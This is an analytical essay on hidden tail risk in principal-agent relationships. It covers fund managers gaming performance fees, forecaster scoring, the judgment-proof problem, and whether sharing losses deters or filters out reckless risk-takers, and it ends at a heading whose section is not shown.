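The hidden bet also misleads anyone who compares records. After ten periods, there is a 90 percent chance that it has never lost. Its recorded average is then a gain of 1 per period, although its true average is −0.51. The sound bet has a true average of 0.8, but there is a 62 percent chance that its recorded average over ten periods is below 1. A principal who picks the better record will therefore choose the hidden bet 56 percent of the time. A principal who also prefers steady results will choose it more often, because its record shows no variation until it loses.

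Taleb points out that when the rare events are gains rather than losses, a short record makes an investment look worse than it is, because it probably doesn't include the rare success that pays for everything else. So someone who hires by track record will tend to reject investors who accept many small losses for the chance of a large gain. Foster and Young warn that unskilled managers may drive out skilled ones unless the skilled ones can prove themselves with something other than past returns.

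### When the assumptions fail

Under the contract, the agent pays none of the loss and so is indifferent to its size. The agent's preference for *rare* losses also assumes that the principal dismisses the agent after any loss and for no other reason, that the periods are independent, and that reputation plays no part.

Dismissal is the main reason the agent chooses the hidden bet. If the principal never dismissed anyone, the agent would earn an average of 0.24 per period from the sound bet and 0.198 from the hidden one, and would choose the sound one. The hidden bet is attractive because the principal punishes a loss of 1 as severely as a loss of 150.

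Suppose instead that the principal dismisses the agent only if the running total falls 3 below its starting point. An agent who makes the sound bet then has a 90 percent chance of keeping the job indefinitely, and expects at least 4.3 over 20 periods, compared with 3.6 from the hidden bet. Taleb and Sandis start with a similar condition on the running total but derive their result from the stricter rule.

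Patience alone doesn't make the agent careful. Without the threat of dismissal, a bet equally likely to gain 3 or lose 10 would earn the agent 0.3 per period, more than either of the other bets, while the principal would lose 3.5 on average.

A principal who inspects an agent's trades might also dismiss the agent before any loss occurs. If each inspection had a one in three chance of exposing the hidden bet, the agent's expected pay from it would fall from 19.8 to 0.58, slightly less than the sound bet offers. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, likewise conclude that postponing bonuses or taking them back later will not stop managers from gaming the system unless their positions and strategies are open to view. However, Taleb and Sandis note that fund companies can close their losing funds and advertise the survivors, so failure in one fund may do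 a manager little harm.

Bad periods also tend to cluster, which makes the hidden bet more attractive. Suppose the chance of a loss in each period is either 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent for the agent's whole career, and both are equally likely. The average chance is still 1 percent, but the agent now expects 132 good periods before a loss instead of 99, because the safer case adds more good periods than the riskier case removes.

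Agents may also lose at the same time. Taleb and Sandis observe that money managers cluster so that a loss looks like an "industry event", which gives clients less reason to dismiss any one of them. Before the financial crisis, the economist Raghuram Rajan argued in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) that financial firms can expose themselves to unlikely risks that their collective behaviour makes more likely. Each firm has little reason to hold back, since its contribution to the danger is small.

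In the model, a fixed reputational penalty for failing does not stop the agent from preferring the hidden bet. If dismissal cost the agent 5 in future earnings, the hidden bet would still be worth 14.8 and the sound one −4.4, because every agent eventually has a bad period and the sound bet brings it sooner. Reputation discourages hidden risks only if large losses damage it much more than small ones.

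Until the loss comes, concern for reputation can even encourage hidden risks. In Makarov and Plantin's model (*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, 2015), fund managers may give up profitable trades for ones that lose money on average but make them look skilful for a while. The best way to do this is to take hidden tail risk, which impatient managers are more likely to do. *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015) models a market in which star funds exploit their status by exposing investors to tail risk, while funds with poor results struggle to attract money.

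### Forecasters

A forecaster who handles no money can build a misleading record in a similar way. Someone who predicts "no loss" for the hidden bet in every period will be right 99 percent of the time. Taleb and Sandis argue that forecasters with nothing at stake gain by predicting likely events of little importance and ignoring unlikely ones, however serious.

A forecast that is usually right can also be a poor guide to action. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader from one of his books who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The trader thinks a rise is more likely but expects any fall to be much larger.

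The same paper measures how much a yes-or-no forecast can leave out. Suppose an insurer knows there is a 1 percent chance of damage above $100 million, and multiplies the two to get an expected cost of $1 million. The true expected cost of such events is about $1.1 million if the damage follows a bell curve, but more than $7 million if it follows the 80/20 pattern.

Even a correct forecast of the size of market moves may not prevent losses. Taleb describes a firm that went bankrupt in 2017 after betting, correctly, that markets would move less than other traders expected. Suppose such a firm earns $1 - x^2$ on a day when the market moves by $x$. If the market moves by 1 on five days and not at all on two, the firm earns 2 over the week. If the market stays still for six days and then moves by 5, the firm loses 18. The average daily move is 0.71 in both weeks.

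Researchers usually score forecasters with more careful measures than a count of correct predictions, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A lower score is better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating their honest probabilities. But this incentive to be honest is very weak for rare events. For an event with a 1 percent chance, an honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who puts the chance at zero has an expected score of 0.0100. It would take a very long record to detect that difference.

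Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, defend forecasting tournaments against Taleb's criticism. The tournaments that Philip Tetlock's team won for the US intelligence agencies used questions whose likely answers fell between 10 and 90 percent, and the team never meant them to measure tail risks. For rare events, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest a logarithmic score, which punishes a forecaster very heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. They concede that their methods for improving forecasts probably help less as events become rarer. Their defence is fair, since a tool for judging whether a government will fall this year can be useful even if it can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe. But the tournament results therefore provide no evidence that good forecasters can judge the probability of disasters.

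Forecasters face the opposite temptation, to exaggerate risk, if people check their predictions only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecaster with one who added 2.5 to each of the same forecasts. Over all outcomes, the best forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the exaggerator's was 2.51. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

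*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters are tempted to exaggerate because they get credit if a predicted disaster happens, and nobody examines the forecast if it doesn't. They benefit from ignoring tail events when people count every prediction equally, but from exaggerating them when people remember only the disasters. Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, including the uneventful ones, with a rule that can give more weight to extremes without rewarding exaggeration.

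## Sharing the loss as a deterrent

The agent in the two-bet example chose the hidden bet because someone else bore the rare, huge loss. The obvious remedy is to make the agent bear part of it. Whether that changes the choice depends on how large the agent's share is and whether the agent can pay it.

### What counts as skin in the game

People have skin in the game when they would share the harm their decisions cause others. Besides financial loss, Taleb and Sandis count physical danger and lost reputation, as when visible malpractice lowers a surgeon's future earnings. They also support a proposal by Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, that legislators who vote for a war should make themselves or their relatives subject to the draft.

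The person responsible need not suffer the same kind of harm as the victim. Hammurabi's code punished the builder of a fatal house with death, but it also made a builder replace goods ruined in a collapse and rebuild the house at his own expense. The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law, concluded that "an eye for an eye" had to be figurative, because under a literal law a blind man who blinded someone would have nothing to forfeit and could go on injuring people with impunity. Taleb and Sandis think this flexibility lets the rule work in an economy of specialists. An engineer need not live below the dam she designed, as long as its collapse would hurt her enough to make her careful.

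Their general rule requires only exposure to "some damage", but a footnote sets a stricter test for fund managers, who must have enough invested in the fund that a bad event could leave them with a net loss. In the two-bet example, an agent who keeps 20 percent of the gains earns an average of 0.198 per period from the hidden bet. The loss of 150 comes once in a hundred periods on average, so the agent has to bear more than 13 percent of it before the bet stops being profitable. An agent who bears 5 percent has some skin in the game but still profits on average from the hidden bet.

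A person who shares only in the gains has no skin in the game. A chief executive with share options becomes rich if the share price doubles, and simply doesn't become rich if it halves. Taleb and Sandis call this optionality, meaning that a person has more to gain than to lose from an uncertain outcome. Such pay aligns managers with shareholders only when the price goes up, though companies often defend it as a way to align the two.

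One-sided bonuses also cost investors more than the advertised rate. If an investor holds two funds that each charge 20 percent of gains, and one gains 10 while the other loses 6, the investor makes 4 before fees and pays 2, which is half the profit. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020) found in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* that the typical 20 percent share came to an effective rate of about 50 percent. Chondrogiannis et al. (2022) show in *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* that one-sided bonuses can also create a conflict of interest between managers and investors when prices and volatility can jump.

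### What a deterrent requires

Sharing a loss is different from preventing it. If a landlord and a tenant agree to split the cost of a flood, the house gets just as wet. The argument that shared losses become rarer losses has four premises:

1. The decision-maker knows more about the danger than the people exposed to it.
2. The decision-maker minds the loss.
3. The decision-maker can lower the risk.
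4. Somebody can make the decision-maker pay.

Clients use a deterrent rather than an order because the agent knows about risks they can't see. A client who could see that a foundation was too shallow would tell the builder to dig deeper. An agent who shares all losses has a reason to avoid hidden bets even if they can't estimate the probabilities, because no disaster would fall only on other people.

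Sharing the loss deters an agent who sees the danger, but it may not deter one who underestimates it. Suppose an agent will pay a full 20 percent of any loss but believes that the hidden bet fails once in 1,000 periods, when it actually fails once in 100. The agent values the hidden bet at 0.17 per period and the sound one at 0.16, and so picks the hidden bet. Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake in time, because the bet so rarely loses.

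Taleb and Sandis acknowledge a real case of this. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found that some overconfident chief executives hold too much of their wealth in their own companies, and Taleb and Sandis accept that this leads them to take more risk. They reply that such people are also more likely to be ruined. That may be a benefit, but it only affects who is in charge after the loss, when the deterrent has already failed.

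People who agree to bear a loss may also not be deterred by it, because they can later pass it on to someone else. One way is to buy liability insurance, which the Soviet Union banned, apparently for fear that it would weaken the deterrent. A fund manager can also pass on a loss by privately taking a position that gains whenever the fund loses. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* concludes that trading restrictions are essential because without them a manager can undo the incentives in the contract.

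An agent may also mind the loss too much. If the agent in our example feels losses three times as strongly as gains, the sound bet is worth $0.24 - 3 \times 0.08 = 0$ to the agent, who then has no reason to take it, even though it would earn the principal 0.64 per period. A surgeon who fears a lawsuit more than she values a success may turn away the patients who most need her.

The ability to lower the risk varies a great deal from one job to another. A mechanic can tighten a bolt, but a junior trader who has to take half her pay in the bank's shares can do nothing about the risks taken in the mortgage department. Nader's proposal is a mixed case because the legislator can vote against the war but the drafted relative cannot. The relative's exposure restrains the legislator only as far as the legislator cares about the relative.

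### When the agent cannot pay

Now let the agent pay 20 percent of the losses as well as keeping 20 percent of the gains. The agent's share of the hidden bet's loss is 30. The table shows what the agent can expect if the principal never dismisses anyone, and if the principal dismisses the agent after the first loss:

| | Sound bet, per period | Hidden bet, per period | Sound bet, total until dismissal | Hidden bet, total until dismissal |
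|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays none of the loss | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 19.8 |
| Agent pays 20 percent | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.4 | −10.2 |
| Agent owes 20 percent but has only 3 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 16.8 |

If the agent must pay the full loss, the hidden bet is unattractive in both cases. But if the agent's total wealth is only 3, the hidden bet becomes attractive again, because the agent loses 3 instead of 30 when the bet fails.

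In the columns without dismissal, an agent who pays nothing for losses prefers the sound bet. Charging a poor agent for losses reverses this preference, because the agent pays in full for the sound bet's small, frequent losses but only a tenth of what is due on the other bet's big loss. Loss-sharing limited to the agent's wealth can therefore push people towards the rare, huge losses it was supposed to prevent. To prefer the sound bet, the agent needs wealth of at least 3.8 without dismissal and 19.4 with it.

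Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard economic analysis. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose at most $100 million.

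Suppose a precaution takes $500 worth of effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It is worth taking because it prevents $1,000 of harm on average. But a person with only $30,000 to lose would save just $300 on average, and so would not take it. Only people with more than $50,000 at stake would. In Shavell's model, people with very little take no care at all, and above that level care increases with wealth.

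These figures assume strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The person with $30,000 who takes the precaution then escapes liability and saves 2 percent of $30,000, or $600, which is more than the effort costs. The negligence rule gives this person more reason to take care because only carelessness puts the $30,000 at risk. This advantage depends on the kind of precaution. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when precautions require money instead of effort. Hammurabi's rule is appealing partly because it doesn't require a court to decide what reasonable care would have been, as a negligence rule does.

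The judgment-proof problem is especially severe for tail events. Suppose a manager receives $1 million for every good year on a bet that fails once in a century. On average, the manager stops gaining from the bet only if failure would cost him or her about $99 million. If the bet fails once in a thousand years, the figure is about $1 billion. The rarer the disaster, the larger the penalty has to be compared with the pay, and the less likely it is that anyone can pay it. Charging the manager a fixed share of losses spares the principal from estimating the probability, but the manager may still be unable to pay.

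### Making up for missing wealth

Shavell considers several remedies, all imperfect. One is to require people to buy liability insurance, so that they pay for the expected harm in advance through the premium and avoid activities that are not worth the price. People who own little will not buy it voluntarily. For the person with $30,000, 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses that somebody else would otherwise bear.

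Compulsory insurance makes people careful only if the insurer can observe what they do and charge accordingly. Otherwise it can make them less careful. An electricity company with $200 million of its own and a compulsory $1 billion policy may cut back on safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk. An insurer of hidden tail risk must also set a premium for an event whose probability nobody knows.

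Another remedy is to admit only people with enough assets, but this excludes some whose activities are worthwhile. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but causes about $100,000 on average. An operator who would gladly pay the $100,000 may not own the $2 million that a regulator demands. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise concludes that both remedies improve some decisions but keep out some people with few assets.

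The law can also hold liable a richer party who controls the person who caused the harm, such as an employer or a parent company. Or it can threaten something other than money. Shavell notes that the fear of prison may restrain people who have too few assets to be deterred by losing them, although imprisonment is expensive for society. Hammurabi's death penalty could likewise deter a builder who had no money.

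Even that penalty has a limit. The builder would be put to death if his house killed its owner, and he would face no greater punishment if it also killed everyone else inside. No banker could lose enough to match the harm of a financial crisis, even if he lost his savings, liberty and life. For the largest disasters, the most one can hope for is a penalty that frightens people into avoiding the risk altogether.

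### Faking skill under any pay scheme

The judgment-proof problem would disappear if agents deposited enough money in advance. Foster and Young show that a difficulty remains even then if the principal sees only results. Their theorem concerns a manager with no skill who wants to beat some benchmark, such as government bonds, by chosen amounts over $T$ years. Let $x_t$ be the factor by which the fund should outgrow the benchmark in year $t$, so that 1.04 means beating it by 4 percent. The manager can achieve any such series, as long as no factor is below 1, with probability at least

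$$\frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}$$

The manager repeats the option-selling scheme described earlier, choosing options each year to fit that year's target. Ignoring interest, if the options sell for $v = 1 - 1/x$ per dollar of payout (about 3.8 cents for $x = 1.04$) and expire unused, the fund grows by the factor $x$. A payout would wipe out the fund, but the chance of one is at most $v$, because shares tend to rise over time and the option price doesn't account for that. The fund therefore survives each year with probability at least $1/x$, and these probabilities multiply over the years. Without knowing how a skilled rival earns the same returns, a manager can match a return of 4 percent above the benchmark every year for ten years with a probability of at least 67.5 percent, or 10 percent above it with a probability of at least 38.6 percent.

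Over ten years at 4 percent a year, the scheme has a 1 in 1.48 chance of growing the fund to 1.48 times what the benchmark would have produced, so on average it only matches the benchmark. The average fee, however, is as large relative to the average fund as a truly skilled manager's. This is why the usual reforms of managers' pay achieve less than one would expect.

A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when a fund exceeds its previous peak, does not deter an unskilled manager, because the manager's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

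Postponing the bonus does little more. In Foster and Young's example, a fund starts with $100 million, beats a safe return of 5 percent by 10 percent every year, and pays its manager's 20 percent bonus only after ten years. The theorem guarantees only about a 39 percent chance that the fund lasts that long, so an unskilled manager may never see the bonus. But if the fund survives, it will be worth $352 million. The bonus is worth $43 million on average, or about $26 million in today's money, and the manager also collects the 2 percent management fee in the meantime. A patient manager loses nothing by waiting, because the fund's growth exactly offsets the chance of a crash.

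Clawbacks, which take back past bonuses after a loss, have an effect only if the loss arrives while the contract is still running. In the two-bet example, a clawback of all earlier pay lowers an agent's expected earnings from the hidden bet over 20 periods only from 3.6 to 3.3. Foster and Young (2010) conclude that managers without skill can still capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled ones, even when contracts include postponed pay, clawbacks or penalties.

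An equity stake, a share of the fund that the manager must own, looks more like real skin in the game. Foster and Young find that it doesn't deter the unskilled manager either, even if the manager cannot offset it with private trades. The options sell at a fair price, so the manager's own stake breaks even on average, and the fees on everybody else's money are pure gain. A stake is a stronger deterrent to a bet that loses money on average, as the hidden bet does. But a manager who owns less than 28 percent of the fund and charges the other investors 20 percent of their gains still profits from that bet. The result also assumes that the manager cares only about the average outcome. A manager with most of a family's savings in one fund might be far more cautious, though Foster and Young point out that a manager can spread this risk by running several funds.

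### Penalties and who they keep out

In theory, penalties are the most promising of the reforms. Suppose a manager must deposit 20 cents for every dollar that investors put in, and forfeits the deposit if the fund crashes. The deposit must stay in safe assets, so a skilled manager who could have earned an extra 10 percent on it gives up 2 cents. This manager will accept the contract only if the fee exceeds 2 cents per dollar invested.

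A manager with no skill can fake the same return with a probability of 10 in 11, and forfeits the deposit otherwise. This manager profits on average if ten fees total more than 20 cents, which again requires a fee above 2 cents. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore also attracts the unskilled one. Foster and Young prove that this holds generally, so a penalty that keeps out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones.

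A fee below 2 cents does deter fakers by making faking unprofitable, as supporters of skin in the game would predict. But the honest and able manager leaves too, so investors gain safety only by losing the service they wanted.

*Incentives in Hedge Funds* (Matsushima, 2010) shows that Foster and Young's result depends on there being no tax on capital gains. If the government takes 20 percent of such gains, the skilled manager gives up only 1.6 cents by leaving the deposit idle, while the unskilled manager's calculation stays the same. Leaving aside tax on the fee itself, any fee between 1.6 and 2 cents now attracts the skilled manager and deters the unskilled one. The best contract in the model is symmetric, with the manager bearing the same share of losses as of gains. The paper also finds that a sufficiently large personal stake can separate the two managers without any penalty, if the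 manager runs it together with the investors' money as a single fund. Foster and Young's conclusion therefore has exceptions, but the range of fees that works is narrow and a regulator would have to set the tax rates with some care.

### Waiting until skill shows

Makarov and Plantin reach a more hopeful conclusion about time. In their model, managers may have real skill, and investors learn about it from results and move their money accordingly. Managers are most tempted to gamble for a better reputation when good results would bring in a lot of new money, especially if they are "fallen stars" who started brilliantly and then disappointed. High-water marks deter this gambling if investors never add or withdraw money in response to results, but generally fail when they do.

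Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract in which the payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. The promised sum also changes so that it is never less than the manager could earn elsewhere, which removes the temptation to leave or renegotiate. The contract works because gambling improves a manager's reputation only until investors discover the manager's true skill. They see this as a justification for the deferral and clawback schemes that regulators and banks were proposing, provided that the timing of payments responds to results.

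The long run may be very long, however. A manager who fakes 4 percent a year has about an even chance of lasting 18 years, and an agent with the hidden bet has an even chance of lasting 69 periods. A contract that relies on time to expose hidden risks is therefore weakest against the rarest ones, and few people would accept a job that delayed their pay until after they retired. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Foster and Young look for a pay scheme that separates skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, while Makarov and Plantin look for one that stops a manager from gambling.

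### Openness as an alternative

Taleb and Sandis claim that where an agent can hide risks and keep the gains, there is "no possible risk management method that can replace skin in the game". Foster and Young's 2010 work suggests otherwise, because it sets the condition that managers' positions be open to view even when contracts take bonuses back after losses. An investor who can see that a fund has sold options that would wipe it out in a market fall does not need a penalty or a ten-year record to decide against investing.

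Taleb and Sandis could reply that they were discussing situations in which the principal cannot see what the agent is doing, and that openness changes the situation. They also doubt that inspection works, as in the case of Hammurabi's builder. Foster and Young lend this doubt some support in an early version of their paper, where they call it extremely challenging to design a measure of risk exposure that managers cannot evade with derivatives such as options. Shavell makes a similar point, that safety regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to work out what to require.

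Their claim is most plausible for a restaurant kitchen or the foundations of a house, where outsiders can see little and the person responsible can pay a meaningful part of the damage. It is much weaker for a large bank, because no manager could cover more than a small fraction of the losses and a supervisor can demand to see the bank's positions, even if it does not always understand them.

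## Sharing the loss as a filter

Sharing the loss may not deter people who underestimate a danger, but it can still protect others from them through a filter effect, because a large enough loss leaves the risk-takers unable to take the same risk again.

### The bad driver

Taleb and Sandis illustrate the filter with traffic. Bad drivers face the same crashes as everyone else, so sooner or later a crash removes them from the road and they stop killing people. In a footnote, they distinguish "crooks of randomness", who exploit chance at others' expense, from the "fooled of randomness", who misread it. Skin in the game is supposed to deter the crooks quickly, but to stop the fooled only in the long run, by ruining them. An unskilled forecaster who had to bet on every forecast would eventually go bankrupt, while one who collects a fee regardless of results can give bad advice for a whole career.

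The glossary of Taleb's 2020 book defines skin in the game as a "filtering mechanism" that removes dangerous people. He thinks plumbing, dentistry, surgery and engineering have such a filter, and that academic fields in which researchers answer only to one another do not. But surgeons don't suffer their patients' injuries. Bad surgeons are removed because poor results are visible and can end a career. A hospital that dismisses a surgeon, or a court that takes away a driver's licence, filters people without making them share the harm.

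Conversely, people can share a loss without being forced to stop taking risks. A trader with $50 million who loses $5 million on a reckless bet may be more careful afterwards, but can make the same bet again. The driving example also makes the filter look stronger than it is, because a driver who hits a pedestrian usually survives.

### Slow where it matters most

Suppose 1,000 people each take a risk that would ruin them, and harm somebody else, in a certain share of years. The table compares a world in which the ruined leave for good with one in which they start again the next year:

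| Chance of ruin each year | Gone within 20 years | Still unharmed after a 40-year career | Disasters in 20 years if the ruined start again | Disasters in 20 years if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 0.01% | 4,000 | 988 |
| 1% | 18% | 67% | 200 | 182 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 96% | 20 | 19.8 |

The filter prevents three quarters of the frequent disasters, but only 9 percent of those that strike once in a century. Two thirds of the people who take the 1 percent risk retire without learning that it was dangerous. These figures assume that nobody replaces the people who leave. If newcomers take the same risk, the filter prevents even fewer disasters.

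Fat tails make matters worse by removing the warning signs. Taleb describes a principle from insurance mathematics that ruin usually comes from a series of bad episodes when tails are thin, but is more likely to come from a single extreme event when they are fat. A car insurer that charges too little will lose money year after year, so its owners can replace the managers before the company fails. An earthquake insurer that charges too little may look well run until an earthquake bankrupts it.

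### Selecting the wrong people

Ruin is a slow way to identify dangerous risk-takers, so employers and investors usually judge people by their results instead. In the earlier two-bet example, the sound bet loses a little in 40 percent of periods and the hidden bet loses a fortune in 1 percent. Suppose 1,000 agents make the sound bet once a year, another 1,000 make the hidden bet, and employers dismiss anyone who has a losing year. After ten years, about 904 of the hidden-risk takers and about 6 of the sound agents remain.

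This happens even if hidden-risk takers are rare to begin with. If there are 10 of them and 990 sound agents, about 9 of the 10 will have a perfect record after ten years, compared with 6 of the 990. An employer who hires only from those with perfect records will choose a hidden-risk taker 60 percent of the time.

Suppose the employer uses a gentler rule and dismisses only agents whose running total falls 3 below its starting point. After ten years, about 910 of 1,000 sound agents remain, along with the same 904 hidden-risk takers. The rule no longer favors the wrong people, but it barely separates the two groups. The difference becomes clear only after a century, when just over 900 sound agents would remain and 366 hidden-risk takers. A filter therefore has to respond to the size of losses rather than their number, and even then it needs a long time.

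Taleb and Sandis cite a May 2013 news report that JPMorgan had joined Bank of America in achieving a "perfect trading record" for a quarter. They call this a sad anecdote because banks tend to earn steadily for years and then lose all their accumulated profits in a short period, as in 1982–83 and 2008. A quarter without losses is almost no evidence that a bank is safe, though it may help the careers of the people who produced it.

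### What the filter needs

The filter works best on people who repeat the same task often. Suppose a good surgeon loses 2 percent of patients and a bad one 4 percent, and each operates on 300 similar patients a year. If the hospital investigates any surgeon with ten or more deaths in a year, it will investigate the bad surgeon in about three years out of four and the good one in about one year out of twelve. Someone who makes one decision a decade, such as whether to merge two banks, makes too few in a career for anyone to draw a similar conclusion.

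The filter also needs many operators who fail independently. If 100 lenders each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any year and their failures are independent, an average of one fails each year, and the chance of more than five failing in the same year is about 1 in 2,000. The survivors can take over the customers. If all 100 hold the same risky mortgages, they have a 1 percent chance each year of all failing together, or about 18 percent over 20 years. The filter then removes every lender at once, including those that only copied the others, and leaves no better lender to replace them.

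In their paper on precaution, Taleb and colleagues see the 2008 crisis as a failure of this kind. Financial firms had become more dependent on one another in the late twentieth century, and calm markets hid how easily one failure could spread. A shock in an independent part of the system would have ruined a few firms, but this one spread around the world.

They also describe an effective filter in nature. A very deadly germ tends to die out because it kills its hosts before they can infect others, so over time the germs that remain are less harmful to their hosts. Diseases that jump from animals to humans are more dangerous because the germs evolved in a different host. Something similar probably applies to new financial products. Surviving a century of ordinary mortgages was weak evidence that lenders could judge new kinds.

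### Do failed managers leave?

The filter also fails if people who are ruined can come back. Most of the evidence is on careers in finance, and it suggests that people who fail there often lose money and rank but are seldom forced out.

Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2018), in *Career Risk and Market Discipline in Asset Management*, collected the career histories of 1,948 people who had worked for hedge fund companies. They compared 582 whose fund closed with 582 similar people whose fund did not. Top managers whose funds closed after two years of below-average returns lost an average of $664,000 a year in pay. However, 86 percent of the affected employees still worked in asset management three years after the closure, and 71 percent of those who had held the highest rank kept it over the next five years. That second share was 84 percent at companies that ran many funds and 65 percent at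 companies that ran few, probably because a company with many funds can move a manager to another one. These figures may understate the setbacks, since people tend to leave demotions out of their online profiles.

Ellul and colleagues found no lasting setback for managers whose funds had done about as well as similar funds before closing. They take this as a sign that employers distinguish bad luck from lack of skill, which may often be true. But a manager who takes the same hidden risk as every rival will also match the average until the disaster, so a filter based on relative results would class that manager as unlucky.

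The consequences for bankers depend on the kind of loan. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) studied 1,436 bankers who arranged large corporate loans between 1994 and 2014. About 5 percent of them left their bank in a typical year. After a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating cut, the banker's likelihood of leaving rose by nearly half. Those who left were more likely to move to a lower-ranked bank and a lower position. Senior bankers and those with more than ten years' experience were less likely to leave, although they presumably had the most influence. Bankers who made unusually many loans were more likely to be promoted.

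Bankers who packaged home loans into securities before 2008 fared much better. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, found that senior people in this business kept their jobs, won promotions and received outside offers about as often as colleagues elsewhere in the same banks, even if they had signed deals that had high losses or led to lawsuits. Griffin and colleagues think the evidence best fits the explanation that top management had implicitly approved of the business.

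The contrast suggests that the filter works less well against tail events. A corporate default can be traced to the banker who made the loan, and such defaults happen often enough for a bank to compare its bankers. The mortgage losses came all at once, after years of profit, in a business that many banks had entered.

The filter also weakens when jobs are plentiful. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, measured hiring at other firms where a bank's staff had former colleagues. Bankers whose borrowers got into trouble were normally more likely to lose or leave their jobs, but a one-standard-deviation improvement in outside opportunities cancelled 80 to 86 percent of this effect. Banks whose staff had better opportunities also lent more to risky companies, without charging noticeably higher interest. Hiring tends to be strongest in a boom, when hidden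 risks are building up, so the filter is likely to be weakest when it would be most useful.

Some employers may prefer the people a filter should remove. In *External Punishment in Finance*, Hamdi, Kalda and Pal compared workers who left after misconduct with workers who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Their results best fit the idea that certain finance firms value characteristics associated with past misconduct and pay more for them.

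The clearest cases of people returning under another company's name come from the American mortgage industry. The Center for Public Integrity's *Subprime lending execs back in business five years after crash* reports that senior executives from all 25 of the largest subprime lenders of 2005 to 2007, which specialised in borrowers with weak credit, were back in the mortgage business by 2013. They included a dozen former founders and chief executives. One executive had run the division of IndyMac that lent to homebuilders. A jury had found that he and two colleagues negligently approved risky loans, and set damages of $169 million, much of which IndyMac's insurers were likely to pay. His new company lent to investors who buy, repair and resell houses.

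This list shows that executives could return, but not how often they did, because the reporters did not count those who never came back. Not everyone on the list had caused a failure, either. The former second-in-command at Countrywide, the largest subprime lender, had left in 2006 and said he had lost his job after disagreements with its other managers. Still, companies disappeared far more reliably than their executives. Bankruptcy removes a firm from the system, but limited liability and insurance usually leave its managers able to start another.

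### Smaller units and barred decisions

Taleb and Sandis accept that some people cannot be made to bear the consequences of their mistakes. In those cases, they would "change the system to lower the consequences of errors", mainly by moving decisions to smaller, local units. In government, their main example, a mayor who ruins the town's finances has to face the neighbours and may feel ashamed, while an official in a large central government may never meet anyone the mistake has hurt. They add that their argument is against centralisation, not against a welfare state, which towns could run.

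They offer no evidence that shame makes local politicians more careful, and a small town may lack the expertise to spot a bad contract. The case for limiting the size of errors is stronger, because in anything fragile one large mistake does more harm than many small ones of the same total size. Small units also help the filter, because there are more of them to compare and a government can more easily let one fail.

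Both benefits depend on the units making different mistakes. Similarly, for investments and pollutants, Taleb and colleagues recommend dividing the total equally among many sources of risk so that no single failure is fatal. They warn that this works best when the sources are unrelated, and that otherwise the total must also shrink. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, 747 American lenders failed, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Most were small, but they depended on the same interest rates and property markets, so many of them got into trouble at the same time.

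For risks to the whole system, Taleb and Sandis go further and say that a certain class of people should never make some decisions. They would also stop academic economists from teaching practitioners, because an economist whose theory ruins a bank does not have to leave the profession. A ban makes sense when one mistake could destroy the system, since a filter removes people only after they have caused harm. But somebody has to decide in advance who is dangerous, and the filter was attractive because it avoided that decision. Taleb and Sandis do not say how to choose, and excluding a whole profession would also exclude its careful members.

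Banning a dangerous action is usually easier than identifying dangerous people. After 2008, American regulators banned many of the worst kinds of mortgage, including "liar loans", which did not require borrowers to prove their income. The executives who returned to the industry could no longer offer these mortgages.

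## Evidence from the liability of bank owners and managers

American banks between the 1860s and the 1930s offer a natural test of whether sharing losses makes people more careful. Under double liability, the shareholders of a failed bank could lose their shares and then owe up to the shares' face value, so someone who had bought $1,000 of shares at face value could lose $2,000. Some states imposed this rule on their banks while neighbouring states did not, and even under the rule some bankers had family wealth that creditors could not seize. The severe depressions that began in 1873 and 1929 then showed which banks had taken the most risk.

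The period has other advantages. Federal deposit insurance did not exist until 1934, and most banks were too small to expect a rescue, so government guarantees did not distort the choices of owners or depositors. Bank managers usually held large blocks of shares. Shareholders paid the extra sum only after their bank had failed, so the money itself could not have prevented any failures. If banks with double liability failed less often, it was because owners or depositors behaved differently.

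### Bankers with rich wives

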